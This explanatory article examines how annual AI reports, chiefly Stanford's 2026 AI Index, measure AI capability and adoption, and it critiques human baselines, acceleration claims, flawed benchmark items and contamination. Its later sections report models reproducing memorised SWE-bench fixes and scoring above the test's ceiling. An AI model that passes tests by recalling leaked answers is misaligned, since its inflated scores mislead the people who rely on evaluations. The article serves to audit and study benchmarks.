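# How annual AI indices measure the pace of AI progress and the spread of its use

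## The annual reports and what they claim

AI indices are recurring reports that collect figures from many sources on how well artificial intelligence (AI) systems do on tests, what they cost to build, how many people and firms use them, and what governments do about them. The best known is the AI Index, from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). HAI writes it for policymakers, researchers, executives, journalists and the general public. The 2026 volume opens with fifteen takeaways.

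The first takeaway in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) begins: "AI capability is not plateauing. It is accelerating and reaching more people than ever." This passage makes three claims: AI systems can do more than before, they are improving faster, and more people use them. Any one of these could be true without the others. Capability could rise by the same amount every year, which would be neither a plateau nor an acceleration. Use could also spread quickly after the tools had stopped improving, because people were still catching up with what already existed.

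Companies produced over 90% of "notable frontier models" in 2025. Several models now meet or exceed human baselines on science questions, problems that mix text and images, and competition mathematics. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which systems repair faults in real software, performance rose from 60% to near 100% of the human baseline in a year. Eighty-eight percent of organisations have adopted AI, and four in five university students use generative AI, which produces text, images or code.

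These figures support the three statements very unevenly. The first figure is about who builds the models and has no bearing on any of the statements. The research chapter gives the same share for "notable AI models", which need not be at the frontier. The comparisons with human baselines show how high capability stands, and the coding figure shows how far it moved in one year. The two adoption figures show how widespread use is, though the Index's co-chairs, Yolanda Gil and Raymond Perrault, add in their preface that the figure for organisations rose. The word "accelerating" requires a comparison of one year's improvement with another's, which the takeaway does not include. The chapter on technical performance repeats the claim for software engineering and computer use, but its example is the same one-year rise in coding.

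### Terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. The human baseline is the score a stated group of people reached on the same benchmark. To put different benchmarks on one chart, the Index team expresses each year's best model score as a percentage of the human baseline. If people get 80 tasks out of 100 right and the model gets 84, the chart shows 105%.

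This explains why the takeaway awkwardly gives the coding figure as a percentage "of meeting the human baseline". A model that scores 100% on this scale does as well as the reference group did, but it may still fail many of the tasks. OODAloop's *The 2026 AI Index Report*, a web digest of the volume, repeats the sentence without that phrase, so its readers will probably think that models now solve nearly every task in the test.

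A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given date, so a chart of frontier progress follows a succession of different models. A benchmark is saturated when top scores are so high that it no longer separates models. Saturation matters for any claim about pace, because a curve that approaches 100% must flatten whether or not the models are still improving. Stanford HAI reports that tests meant to last for years now saturate in months.

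An adoption rate is the share of a stated population that reports or shows use of AI within a stated period. The 88% for organisations, the four in five for students, and the 53% of the population that Stanford HAI gives elsewhere for generative AI cover different populations, so readers cannot add them up or put them in a single series. A firm may count as an adopter even if only one of its departments uses AI.

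An invented example illustrates the difference between a level, a rate and an acceleration. Suppose the best model scores 40 points on a test in the first year, 50 in the second and 60 in the third. The level in the third year is 60, the rate of progress is 10 points a year, and there is no acceleration. If the third score is 65 instead, the rate rises from 10 points a year to 15, so progress has accelerated. Two scores give only one rate, so detecting acceleration takes at least three, however large the jump in a single year.

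Whether progress is accelerating also depends on the scale. If a system's yearly scores out of 100 are 80, 90 and 95, its gains have slowed from 10 points to 5, but its errors have halved each year, which is a steady pace. If a system can handle tasks that take a person one hour, then two, then four in successive years, the yearly gain in hours is growing, but the doubling time stays at one year. Both descriptions are correct in each case, so any claim that AI is accelerating should include the scale, which the first takeaway omits.

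### Where the AI Index comes from

The AI Index grew out of an older and slower project, AI100's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*. That project goes back to a panel on the long-term future of AI that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, held in 2008 and 2009. The computer scientist Eric Horvitz concluded that the panel's questions were too large for one study and proposed a century-long programme, which Stanford accepted in 2014. The archive on Stanford HAI's *AI Index* site has an edition for every year from 2017 to 2026 except 2020, so the 2026 volume is the ninth.

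That volume came out in April 2026. Its nine chapters cover research and development, technical performance, responsible AI, economy, science, medicine, education, policy and governance, and public opinion. Science and medicine each have their own chapter for the first time. A small staff under the editor-in-chief, Sha Sajadieh, put it together with dozens of outside contributors, and used ChatGPT and Claude to help refine and copy-edit the drafts.

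A steering committee of eighteen people leads the work. Most hold university posts, but Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes Claude, and James Manyika is at Google. Juan Carlos Niebles has posts at Stanford and Salesforce, and Yoav Shoham has one at AI21 Labs, a model developer. Seven organisations supplied data: the research group Epoch AI, the code-hosting site GitHub, LinkedIn, the consultancy McKinsey, and the data firms Lightcast, Quid and Zeki. Some of these also have a commercial interest in AI. In the introduction, the co-chairs acknowledge that organisations with a stake in the technology's success produce much of the field's data.

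There is no evidence that a company has distorted any particular figure, and the list of names does not show that one has. The origin of the test scores is a more serious concern.

### How Stanford compiles it

The Index team mostly collects measurements that others have made. It takes benchmark scores from leaderboards, public repositories and what companies publish about their own models, including papers, blog posts and product announcements. Stanford HAI writes that the AI Index "assumes that company-reported results are accurate." In the same chapter, it mentions outside evaluators who found models performing worse in independent tests than their developers had reported, and warns that nonstandard prompting makes comparisons unreliable. The introduction calls the volume an "independently sourced picture" of AI, but this describes the choice of material better than it describes the scores,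 some of which come from the companies themselves.

If developers overstate their scores by three points every year, the reported level is three points too high, but the yearly gain is correct because both years contain the same error. If the overstatement grows because competition for the top of the leaderboards grows, part of the measured gain is spurious, and an apparent acceleration may be spurious too. Relying on developers' scores is therefore fairly safe for the claim that capability is rising, at least where the gains are large. It is riskier for the claim that the rise is speeding up, which depends on comparing one year's gain with another's.

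The scores describe the field as of early 2026, and Stanford HAI notes that later models may have surpassed them. One of its measures comes from Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In March 2026 Anthropic led that ranking, followed by xAI and Google, with only nine points between first and third. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that Google was in the lead by early October. An annual report is therefore a poor guide to who is ahead, but a better one to changes over several years, provided that its measures stay the same.

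This long report also contains slips. The best model's success rate at reading analogue clocks is 50.1% in the takeaways but 50.6% in the highlights of the technical chapter. The half-point difference is unimportant, but it is a reason to check a figure against its chapter before quoting it.

### What the Index measured in 2021

The measures have changed over time. The fourth edition, *The AI Index 2021 Report* (Zhang, Mishra, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2021), had nine takeaways and seven chapters, one of them on diversity in the field. Two takeaways were about what AI systems could do. The others covered investment in drug discovery, the careers and origins of new PhDs (two takeaways), the ethnic make-up of new PhDs, Chinese and American citations, the state of AI ethics, and mentions of AI in the United States Congress. None of the nine gave a figure for how many people or firms used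 AI.

The claim about capability was modest by 2026 standards. Systems could compose text, audio and images that people had trouble telling from the real thing, "for some constrained applications". The editors already complained about the tests. Researchers had built SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, because systems had become too good for its predecessor, GLUE, but systems quickly reached human level on SuperGLUE too. Performance was also starting to flatten on some of the largest computer vision benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that the field needed harder tests, not that progress in vision was ending.

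The 2026 edition includes SuperGLUE among the older benchmarks on which models have passed the human baseline, and attention has moved to tests in which a system operates a computer or repairs software. This is sensible, since a saturated test can't measure further progress. But comparing the pace of progress around 2020 with the pace around 2025 requires combining scores from different tests, and the result depends on how one combines them. The 2021 team saw part of this difficulty. It noted that most measures show the best system at each date on a fixed benchmark, and it tried out metrics that let the benchmark evolve. It applied these metrics to two narrow problems, automated theorem proving and the satisfiability of logical formulas.

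The economic figures changed as much. In 2021 the economy chapter's highlights covered hiring, job postings, private investment and a McKinsey survey on whether the pandemic had changed firms' spending on AI. Half of the respondents saw no effect, and 27% reported spending more. The 2026 edition reports adoption rates for organisations and whole populations, and an estimate of generative AI's value to consumers.

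### The other recurring reports

The International AI Safety Report (2026) is the nearest thing to an official assessment. According to Dnes.bg's *Ще ни отнеме ли ИИ работните места*, a Bulgarian news summary, the 2023 global AI safety summit commissioned it as a yearly study of technical progress and its risks, and the first edition followed in January 2025. It aims to describe the evidence and makes no policy recommendations to governments. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, with an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Its findings resemble Stanford's on two of the three statements, that capabilities "have continued to improve rapidly" and that adoption has been swift, though uneven across the world. The highlights Bengio's office released with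 the edition contain no claim that the improvement is speeding up.

Nathan Benaich, who has invested in AI companies since 2013, writes the annual State of AI Report. The ninth edition came out on 8 October 2026. Benaich selects the research and business news he thinks worth attention, and he names some of his own holdings in the report. He also publishes predictions each year and grades them the next, so readers can check some of his judgements. Like Stanford HAI, he finds that models are approaching the maximum scores within months on benchmarks meant to challenge them for years.

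AI100, the parent project, reports every five years. For each report, a standing committee recruits a new panel of researchers and asks it the same standing questions, now twelve, so that answers from different decades will be comparable. The third report, by a panel of twelve led by Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford, appeared on 10 November 2026. It is newer than the other three; in late November HAI's site still showed the April volume as the latest AI Index. Smith (2026) lists the panel's conclusions in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*. The panel calls the pace of the past five years unprecedented and expects the next five to bring as many surprises "if the current pace is sustained". It also argues that the method behind the recent advances, building systems with ever more data and computing power, is running into limits. The panel's forecast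 depends on progress staying fast and does not commit it to the view that progress will accelerate.

Agreement among these reports should count for somewhat less than agreement among unconnected reports. Constantin (2026) notes in *Stanford AI100 report* that HAI houses both AI100 and the AI Index, and that Toby Walsh, who sits on the Index's steering committee, was also a member of Wooldridge's panel. The 2021 edition of the Index acknowledged Benaich's State of AI Report among its contributors.

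## Test scores compared with human performance

The comparisons with people in the first takeaway come from a chart near the start of the Index's technical chapter. It follows eleven benchmarks between 2012 and 2025, from naming the objects in photographs to operating a computer, on a single vertical axis. The tests have little in common, so Stanford HAI gives each year's best score as a percentage of the human baseline:

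relative score = 100 × (best model's score that year ÷ human baseline)

GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions on which the model must choose between several very similar answers. The best model of 2025 got 93% right and the expert validators 81.2%, so the model's relative score is 93 ÷ 81.2, or 114.5%. MMMU consists of college-level questions that mix text with diagrams, tables and equations. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had scored 88.2% on it, compared with 88.6% for the best human expert, for a relative score of 99.5%. OSWorld has 369 tasks on a real computer, involving files, web pages and desktop applications. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 completed 66.3% of them, compared with about 72.4% for computer science students, for a relative score of 91.6%.

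On MMMU, the best model scores 0.4 points below the best human expert. This doesn't quite fit the takeaway, which lists multimodal reasoning among the fields where models "meet or exceed" human baselines. The claim would presumably be true if the baseline were a typical expert.

### What the conversion changes

The height of a line on this chart depends partly on how hard people found the test. A perfect score would put a model at 113% of human performance on MMMU but 138% on OSWorld, because people failed a larger share of the OSWorld tasks. A model at 110% on both tests would answer almost every MMMU question correctly but still fail a fifth of the OSWorld tasks.

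The ratio can also make a large lead look small. On GPQA Diamond, the model's score is 114.5% of the experts' score, but the model gets 7 questions in 100 wrong while the experts get almost 19 wrong. The chart shows only the ratio, so readers can't see from it that the model makes fewer than half as many mistakes.

Dividing every score on a test by the same human baseline rescales the curve without changing its shape. If the raw gain doubles from one year to the next, the relative gain doubles too. The baseline therefore cannot help show that capability is accelerating, though it may help show that capability is high.

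The chart also has too few points to support Stanford HAI's claim of acceleration on SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld. OSWorld appeared in 2024, and UW-Madison Data Science's online guide *SWE-bench* dates the original SWE-bench to a 2024 paper. The chart has one point a year and stops in 2025, so it has about two points for each test, and detecting an acceleration takes at least three. Scores from within each year might still show an acceleration.

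GPQA Diamond has a longer history of scores, and recent gains on it have been small in percentage points. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7% in late 2024, and the highest score in 2025 is 93%, a gain of about five points out of the roughly twelve that remained. The share of wrong answers fell by more than 40% over the same period, so the small gain in points does not clearly show a slowdown either.

### Who the humans were

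The horizontal line at 100% represents the performance of expert validators on GPQA Diamond and of computer science students on OSWorld, where the students took a median of about two minutes per task. Stanford HAI's separate chart of MMMU scores uses the single best expert, so "human level" can mean anything from a capable student to an outstanding specialist.

The human baseline depends on the test conditions as much as on who takes the test. LongBench v2, which is not on the main chart, tests the understanding of very long documents. Human experts scored 53.7% and the best model scored 57.7%, or 107% of the human baseline. But the experts had a limit of 15 minutes. With an afternoon for each document, they would probably have done better, and the model's same score would then have been below 100% of the baseline.

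The model's score is also the best of many, from companies that release new versions several times a year, while the human score usually comes from one group of people who took the test once. The comparison is still useful when the human baseline is well documented: a model at 115% of such an expert baseline answers those questions better than those experts did, under those conditions. Readers need a description of the baseline to interpret the comparison, and none is given for SWE-bench Verified.

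### The missing baseline for SWE-bench Verified

Each SWE-bench task starts from a real fault reported on GitHub. The model receives the report and the software as it stood at the time, and has to write a patch, a set of changes to the code. As UW-Madison Data Science explains, graders then run the same tests that validated a human programmer's repair. The score is the share of tasks in which the model's patch passes all the tests. SWE-bench Verified is a version with tasks that people have checked. In *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI explains that when it runs this version, it cuts off network access and deletes each project's later history, because that history contains the human solution.

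The headline figure for this test is a rise from 60% to near 100% of the human baseline. But the top score on the Index's own leaderboard chart is 76.8%, held by Claude 4.5 Opus in February 2026. Both figures can be right only if the human baseline is not much above 76.8%.

Neither the chapter nor its appendix gives that baseline. The appendix explains where the model scores come from and lists the works cited. If the Index team recorded a value, it would be in the raw data that the team shares separately. The volume does not identify the humans or describe how they took the test.

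If "near 100%" means 95% to just under 100%, and the best raw score was 76.8%, then the baseline is between 76.8 ÷ 1.00 and 76.8 ÷ 0.95, or roughly 77% to 81%. On the same assumption, 60% of the baseline in 2024 corresponds to a raw score of 46% to 48%. The raw score therefore rose by about 30 percentage points over the year, which is still a very large gain but a quarter smaller than the 40-point gain in the headline figures.

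The source of a human baseline of 77% to 81% is unclear. Every task has a human-written repair that passes the tests, so the obvious baseline is 100%. The best model would then be at about 77% of the baseline, which is not near 100%. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, published another possible value. For its *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), software maintainers judged whether they would accept patches into their projects, and they would have accepted only 68% of the human-written repairs. Against a baseline of 68%, a score of 76.8% would come to 113%, but Stanford HAI writes that models are still below the human level on this test. METR's figure also measures the maintainers' judgement rather than results on the automated tests.

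The Index team may have a good source for its baseline, or it may have used higher model scores than those in the leaderboard chart, which would raise the implied baseline. Until the team names its source, the raw score is the better figure to quote.

Several outlets left out the human baseline when they reported these figures. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) has performance jumping "from 60 to nearly 100 percent in a single year". Stark Insider's *2026 Artificial Intelligence Index Report from Stanford HAI* (2026) also wrongly calls the two figures "coding scores". OODAloop had already omitted the baseline. Analytics Drift's *The Stanford AI Index 2026 Is Out* (2026) kept the words "of the human baseline", so the correct wording was available in press coverage from the day of the release. The omission is understandable, because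 a sentence in Stanford HAI's own technical chapter also says that performance rose from approximately 60% to close to 100% without mentioning the baseline, although the chart beside it supplies the context.

Actual scores later came close to the mistaken figure. AI Tech Connect's *How to Read the June 2026 SWE-bench Leaderboard* (2026) reports that independent trackers put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9% on 1 June, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about 88.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 88.6%. These are raw scores, and the highest would be between 116% and 122% of the implied baseline of 77% to 81%.

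Only part of the rise from 76.8% to 93.9% in four months is progress, however. Scores also depend on the harness, the software that lets a model read files and run commands. Stanford HAI used only results from one common harness for its leaderboard chart. Steel.dev, whose tracker *SWE-bench Verified* also lists the 93.9%, warns that its sources differ in harness, time limits and permitted tools. In the AI Index's timeline of model releases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a score of at least 77.2%, but in the leaderboard chart it has 71.4%. This difference of almost six points between two set-ups is larger than the gap between most neighbouring models on the chart.

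OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. One reason it gives, in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, is that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original human-written repair.

### How far the harder tests have moved

The table shows the figures from the 2026 AI Index alongside later records and changes in the tasks. For FrontierMath, the later figure comes from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

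| Test | Earlier score | Score in the 2026 AI Index | Human reference in the Index | Task set and later record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | under 10% (2024) | 38.3% (2025) | none | 2,700 questions |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | near 0% (2024) | 31.3% (end of 2025) | none | corrected set of 43 problems since June 2026; 97.6% in September 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | new in 2025 | 84.6% (February 2026) | none | updated version of a 2019 test |
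| OSWorld | roughly 12% | 66.3% | about 72.4% | 369 tasks |
| SWE-bench Verified | 60% of the human baseline (2024) | 76.8% (February 2026) | not stated | 93.9% in June 2026, with differing harnesses |

The record score on a fixed set of tasks cannot fall, so the figures for Humanity's Last Exam, ARC-AGI-2 and OSWorld are minimums for late 2026. They are probably well below the current best scores, given how quickly the other records rose.

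Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-level questions from dozens of academic subjects, each with a single answer that a computer can check. Stanford HAI uses a 30-point rise in scores on the exam to illustrate a highlight about AI "surpassing human-level performance". The rise is impressive, but it doesn't show AI surpassing humans, because the chart has no human score and the best model still got more than 60% of the questions wrong.

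FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest level of a set of original mathematics problems, and its problems may take experienced mathematicians hours or days. In April Stanford HAI wrote that the best models failed about two-thirds of them and that the test "is designed to stay difficult". By September GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, had solved nearly all of them. The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch AI had meanwhile found and corrected errors in many problems. A model that solves a problem correctly is marked wrong if the answer key is wrong, so part of the 66-point difference may come from the corrections. Even so, models must have improved a great deal for one to solve nearly all of the 43 problems, which are still research-level mathematics.

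ARC-AGI-2 consists of grid puzzles. The model sees a few solved examples, infers the rule and applies it to a new grid. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 77.1%, while some other systems on the same chart scored near 40%. Very few models scored near the top on this test, although the leading companies were almost level in the Arena ranking, which is based on users' votes.

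Scores on several tests of agents, systems that carry out a series of actions on their own, rose as steeply as those on OSWorld. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents compile code and set up servers from a command line, the record rose from 20% in February 2025 to 77.3% a year later. On GAIA, whose questions require web browsing and file handling, the record rose from about 20% to 74.5% between January and September 2025, while people score 92%. On Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity exercises, the record rose from 15% in 2024 to 93%.

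TaxEval tests models on more than 1,500 expert-verified tax questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led in early 2026 with 77.1%, less than three points above the 74.5% scored by a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o released more than a year earlier, in November 2024. That version of GPT-4o also scored slightly higher than the newer Claude Opus 4.5 did without extended reasoning. On CaseLaw, which tests legal research in recent court decisions, the older GPT-4.1 came second with 69.9%, well ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 62.1%.

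It isn't clear why these professional tests moved so little. The models may have improved less at tax and case law than at coding, or flawed questions and strict grading may limit how high any model can score. Stanford HAI does report that models repeatedly rely on general knowledge in CaseLaw instead of the documents they are given. Neither test is among the eleven on the main chart, which would look less dramatic if it included them.

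### Clocks and household robots

Stanford HAI stresses how uneven AI performance is, using the phrase "jagged frontier". Its main example is reading analogue clocks, which ClockBench tests with 720 questions on 180 clock designs. People read the clocks correctly about 90% of the time. The best model in March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting, scored 50.6%, or 56% of the human baseline. When people were wrong, their median error was three minutes, compared with between one and three hours for the models.

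The takeaway sets this result, from an OpenAI model, beside the gold medal that Google's Gemini Deep Think won at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The Decoder and Stark Insider both wrongly took the two results to come from the same model. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro read 32.2% of the clocks correctly, and Claude Opus 4.6, which topped the Arena ranking in the same month, read 8.9%. The frontier on the main chart uses the best score on each test, whichever model achieved it, and any single model's performance is more uneven than the frontier.

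A 2025 study by Fu and colleagues, which Stanford HAI summarises, partly explains the clock failures. The researchers trained models on 5,000 artificial clock images. The models got better at reading familiar styles, but the improvement did not carry over to real photographs, distorted dials or thinner hands. When a model confused the hour hand with the minute hand, it also got worse at judging where the hands pointed. The researchers attributed the difficulty more to combining several visual cues within one picture than to a shortage of training images.

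Still, this weakness is shrinking. GPT-5.2, an earlier model in the same family as the record holder, scored 15% on ClockBench, so OpenAI more than tripled its result within two version numbers. The contrast between this failure and an Olympiad medal is good evidence that high scores on one skill do not transfer to another, but it is not good evidence of a lasting limit.

The Index should have described its robot figure more carefully. Its takeaway is that robots succeed in only 12% of household tasks, and the chapter highlights describe these as "real household tasks". The number comes from BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of 1,000 activities in simulated homes. Its designers based the activities on a survey of the chores people would like a robot to do. In a 2025 competition on this benchmark, the best team completed 12.4% of the tasks in full. With partial credit for the steps its system finished,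 the team scored about 26%.

The 12% score on household activities and the 89.4% score on RLBench both come from simulations, although Stanford HAI attributes the gap to the difference between predictable laboratory settings and unpredictable households. RLBench's tasks are short, such as picking up or stacking objects, and the systems see 100 demonstrations of each of the 18 tasks. The household activities are long, and the robot has to move around and handle many objects in turn. The gap therefore mainly reflects the length and variety of the tasks. Neither test measures how often robots succeed in actual homes, where the rate could well be lower than 12% because real rooms contain surprises that a simulation leaves out.

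Scores on RLBench have also risen steadily, from about 48% in 2022. The systems tested on it are specialised robot controllers rather than the language models that lead the other tests, so their progress could speed up or stall independently.

### From a test score to a job

A ratio to a human baseline can show that a model has matched or passed a stated group of people on a stated set of tasks, and it makes the remaining gaps on other tests easy to see. It is much weaker evidence that AI can do a job than the chart suggests. Stanford HAI acknowledges that the chart includes only tasks that lend themselves to structured evaluation and may not capture what real deployment requires.

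Such tasks come with a clear statement of the problem and a way to check the answer, which a programmer's work often lacks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 75.6% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, where someone has already found and described the fault. On Vibe Code Bench, which asks for a complete web application from a written request, the same model succeeded about 57% of the time. In early 2026, the top score on a test of typical entry-level financial analyst tasks was 63.3%. All these scores will have risen since, but as one would expect, they are lower on tasks that more closely resemble real work.

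A patch can fix the fault and pass the automated tests but still be unacceptable to the people who maintain the code. METR measured both the share of patches that passed the tests and the share that maintainers would accept, each as a percentage of what the human-written repairs achieved. On that scale, the acceptance rate was on average about 24 points lower than the pass rate, and it rose 9.6 points a year more slowly. If that slower rise holds, automated scores overstate the pace of progress as well as its level. METR calls the finding about pace shaky, and it is best treated as a reason to repeat the study.

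Rewording a problem can lower a model's score even when the underlying problem stays the same. PlanBench tests whether a model can plan a sequence of actions, such as stacking blocks in a given order. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 21 of 45 block-stacking problems, but only 12 when researchers disguised the task descriptions. LAMA, a conventional planning program, solved 28 in both versions. Part of GPT-5's score evidently depended on recognising the usual form of the problem, which problems at work seldom take.

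When a benchmark tests tasks separately and gives each one a single final score, the scores also don't show whether a worker would catch and fix mistakes during a longer job. Suppose a job has ten steps and an AI system gets each one right 90% of the time. If the steps are independent and nobody checks the results, the system completes the whole job about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). A person with the same success rate on each step will usually do much better, because people notice many of their mistakes and go back or ask someone. An AI system that could detect and repair its own mistakes would gain in the same way.

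Most of these tests compare a model working alone with a person working alone, but many firms have people supervise and correct the model. Stanford HAI cites a proposal by Haupt and Brynjolfsson for "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI system solve the tasks together. A model that scores 70% of the human baseline might help a person more than one that scores 110%, if the person can spot the first model's errors at a glance but needs hours to find the second's rare ones.

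## Audits of the tests themselves

The scores compared so far are only as reliable as the tests that produced them. A question may be ambiguous, the answer key may be wrong, the grading program may reject correct answers, or the models' training data may have included the answers. Several teams have looked for these faults in well-known benchmarks and found more than most readers probably assume.

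Whether a fault makes progress look slower or faster depends on how models do on the broken tasks. Suppose that a share b of the tasks is broken, and that a model passes a share s of the sound tasks and a share g of the broken ones. Then:

score = (1 − b) × s + b × g

If a fifth of a test's tasks are broken and always reject correct work, models that answer correctly score zero on those tasks. A gain of 10 points on the sound tasks then raises the overall score by only 8, and even a perfect model scores 80%, so the test understates progress. But if newer models have learned from their training data which answers the broken tasks accept, their scores rise without any gain in skill.

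### Questions that strong models get wrong

MMLU has 14,000 multiple-choice exam questions in 57 fields, too many for experts to reread. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) borrowed a method from the design of human exams to choose which questions to recheck. A question may be flawed if strong models tend to fail it while weak models pass.

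The researchers start from the common practice of summarising a model by its average score. If that average captures everything the answers show about a model's ability, all the questions must measure a single ability, and more able models must be more likely to get each one right. Then no two questions should have negatively correlated results. For each of nine benchmarks, the team estimated these correlations from the right-or-wrong results of between 40 and 91 models. It then picked the 50 most suspicious questions from each benchmark and gave them to reviewers, including two medical professionals for the medical tests and a native speaker for a Thai exam.

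Some of the faults are plain mistakes. The answer key for one econometrics question defines a "parsimonious" model as one with too many variables, when the term means one with as few as possible. In GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the grading program accepted "$7" as the answer to one question but rejected "$7.00". Most such faults lower scores, but a few raise them. On one question in a safety benchmark, any answer that mentioned consulting a professional passed, whatever else it contained.

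The method cannot flag a question that every model fails, because the results don't vary, and a wrong answer key on a very hard test may produce exactly this result. It can also wrongly flag a sound question that calls for a different skill from the rest, so the experts' review is essential.

### The Index's 42% error rate

Stanford HAI cites this study for one of its chapter highlights, that error rates reach "up to 42% on widely used evaluations". Its text gives a range of invalid questions from 2% on MMLU's mathematics questions to 42% on GSM8K. But the axis of the accompanying chart has the label "Precision@50", which is a different quantity:

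Precision@50 = flagged questions that experts confirmed as invalid ÷ 50

This is a share of the 50 most suspicious questions, so it is weak evidence about the rest of the test. The numbers on the Index's chart cannot be precisions either. Each of the 50 questions counts for 2%, so every precision must be an even percentage, but the chart includes 9%, 23% and 31%. The highest precision that Truong and colleagues report is 84%, or 42 out of 50, and their chart shows the number of confirmed questions beside each bar. The Index team almost certainly mistook these counts for percentages.

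Reviewers confirmed flaws in 42 of the 50 flagged questions on GSM8K and 2 of the 50 on MMLU's mathematics questions. This means at least 4.2% of the 997 GSM8K questions in the study were flawed, and the share could be higher because the reviewers saw only the flagged ones. An earlier revision of GSM8K had labelled 88 questions, or 8.8%, invalid. *Squashing Fantastic Bugs*, a Stanford HAI news article about the study, puts the figure at up to one in twenty, far below the 42% in the institute's annual report.

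A higher figure is defensible if it includes grading mistakes. Truong and colleagues had a language model and then people inspect the first 100 questions of GSM8K. They found about 30 invalid questions, 28 of them because of faulty grading, as with the ice creams. A better grading program would remove most of these errors without changing the questions. The 42% figure is wrong whether or not grading mistakes are counted, and anyone who quotes an error rate for GSM8K should say whether it includes them.

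Even a small share of faulty questions can change a ranking when most models score near the top. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom before the earlier revision and second from the top after it. Faulty questions affect a long trend less, because the same ones lower scores every year until the models approach the maximum score.

### The ceiling on SWE-bench Verified

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the record rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slowdown. For its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), at least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

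In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the automated tests require a detail that the task description never mentions. For example, the tests for one task on pylint, a program that checks Python code, require a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that gives the function another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests check for functionality that the description doesn't ask for. The human repair behind one task fixed three faults, but the description covers only one, so a model that fixes just that fault fails the tests for the other two. Another 5.1% of the tasks have miscellaneous problems.

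OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks and found 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks, to be flawed. At least 16.4% of the full set is therefore flawed, and the true share may be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. If the 82 flawed tasks were impossible to pass without knowing the hidden tests, a model without that knowledge could score at most 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The record of 80.9% was already close to that limit, so the slowdown in scores was weak evidence that models had stopped improving.

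The 93.9% reported for Claude Mythos Preview in June 2026 is well above this ceiling. It corresponds to about 470 tasks, so the model must have passed around 50 of the 82 flawed tasks even if it passed all 418 others. OpenAI describes the flawed tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", so the model could have passed some of them by lucky guesses, but contamination is a likelier explanation for many of the 50.

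### Contamination

SWE-bench tasks come from public software projects, whose code many AI developers use for training. A model may therefore have been trained on the human-written fixes. OpenAI first suspected this when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter, `edit_only`, that was not in the task description. The model's written reasoning included the detail that the parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of Django, the software being repaired.

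OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 could see the solution and had up to 15 turns to vary its questions, while another model judged how much task-specific detail the answers contained. For some tasks, all three models reproduced the original repair or exact wording from the description. Gemini did so in one case when the prompt identified the task only by its number.

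This is good evidence that the models have memorized parts of the test, but OpenAI does not report how many tasks they memorized or how much this raised their scores. Memorization exaggerates progress only if its effect on scores grows over time, since an equal boost every year would not change the trend. The effect probably does grow, because each new generation of models can train on more copies and discussions of a public test.

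Strict tests lower scores on this benchmark, while memorization raises them, especially on the strict tasks, where a model needs details that the description leaves out. OpenAI concludes that improvements on the benchmark no longer reflect real improvements in software development. That conclusion is reasonable for scores above 80%, but less convincing for the one-year rise that the AI Index highlights, because most of that rise took place well below the ceiling, where models still had many sound tasks left to solve.

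### The replacement fails too

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder test with 731 public tasks from the data company Scale AI. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, made the same switch for its public dashboard, as it explains in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* used an automated filter to pick out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then ran the tests and read the surrounding code for each one, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the full set. In parallel, five engineers reviewed each suspicious task and found 249 broken ones, or 34.1%.

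Some of the tasks that OpenAI counts as broken are too easy, because their tests check so little that an incomplete repair can pass. This raises scores. It was the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the AI-assisted review. Excluding these tasks leaves 23% to 25% broken and puts the ceiling on scores at 75% to 77%, compared with the ceiling of about 70% that OpenAI's rounded estimate of 30% broken seems to imply.

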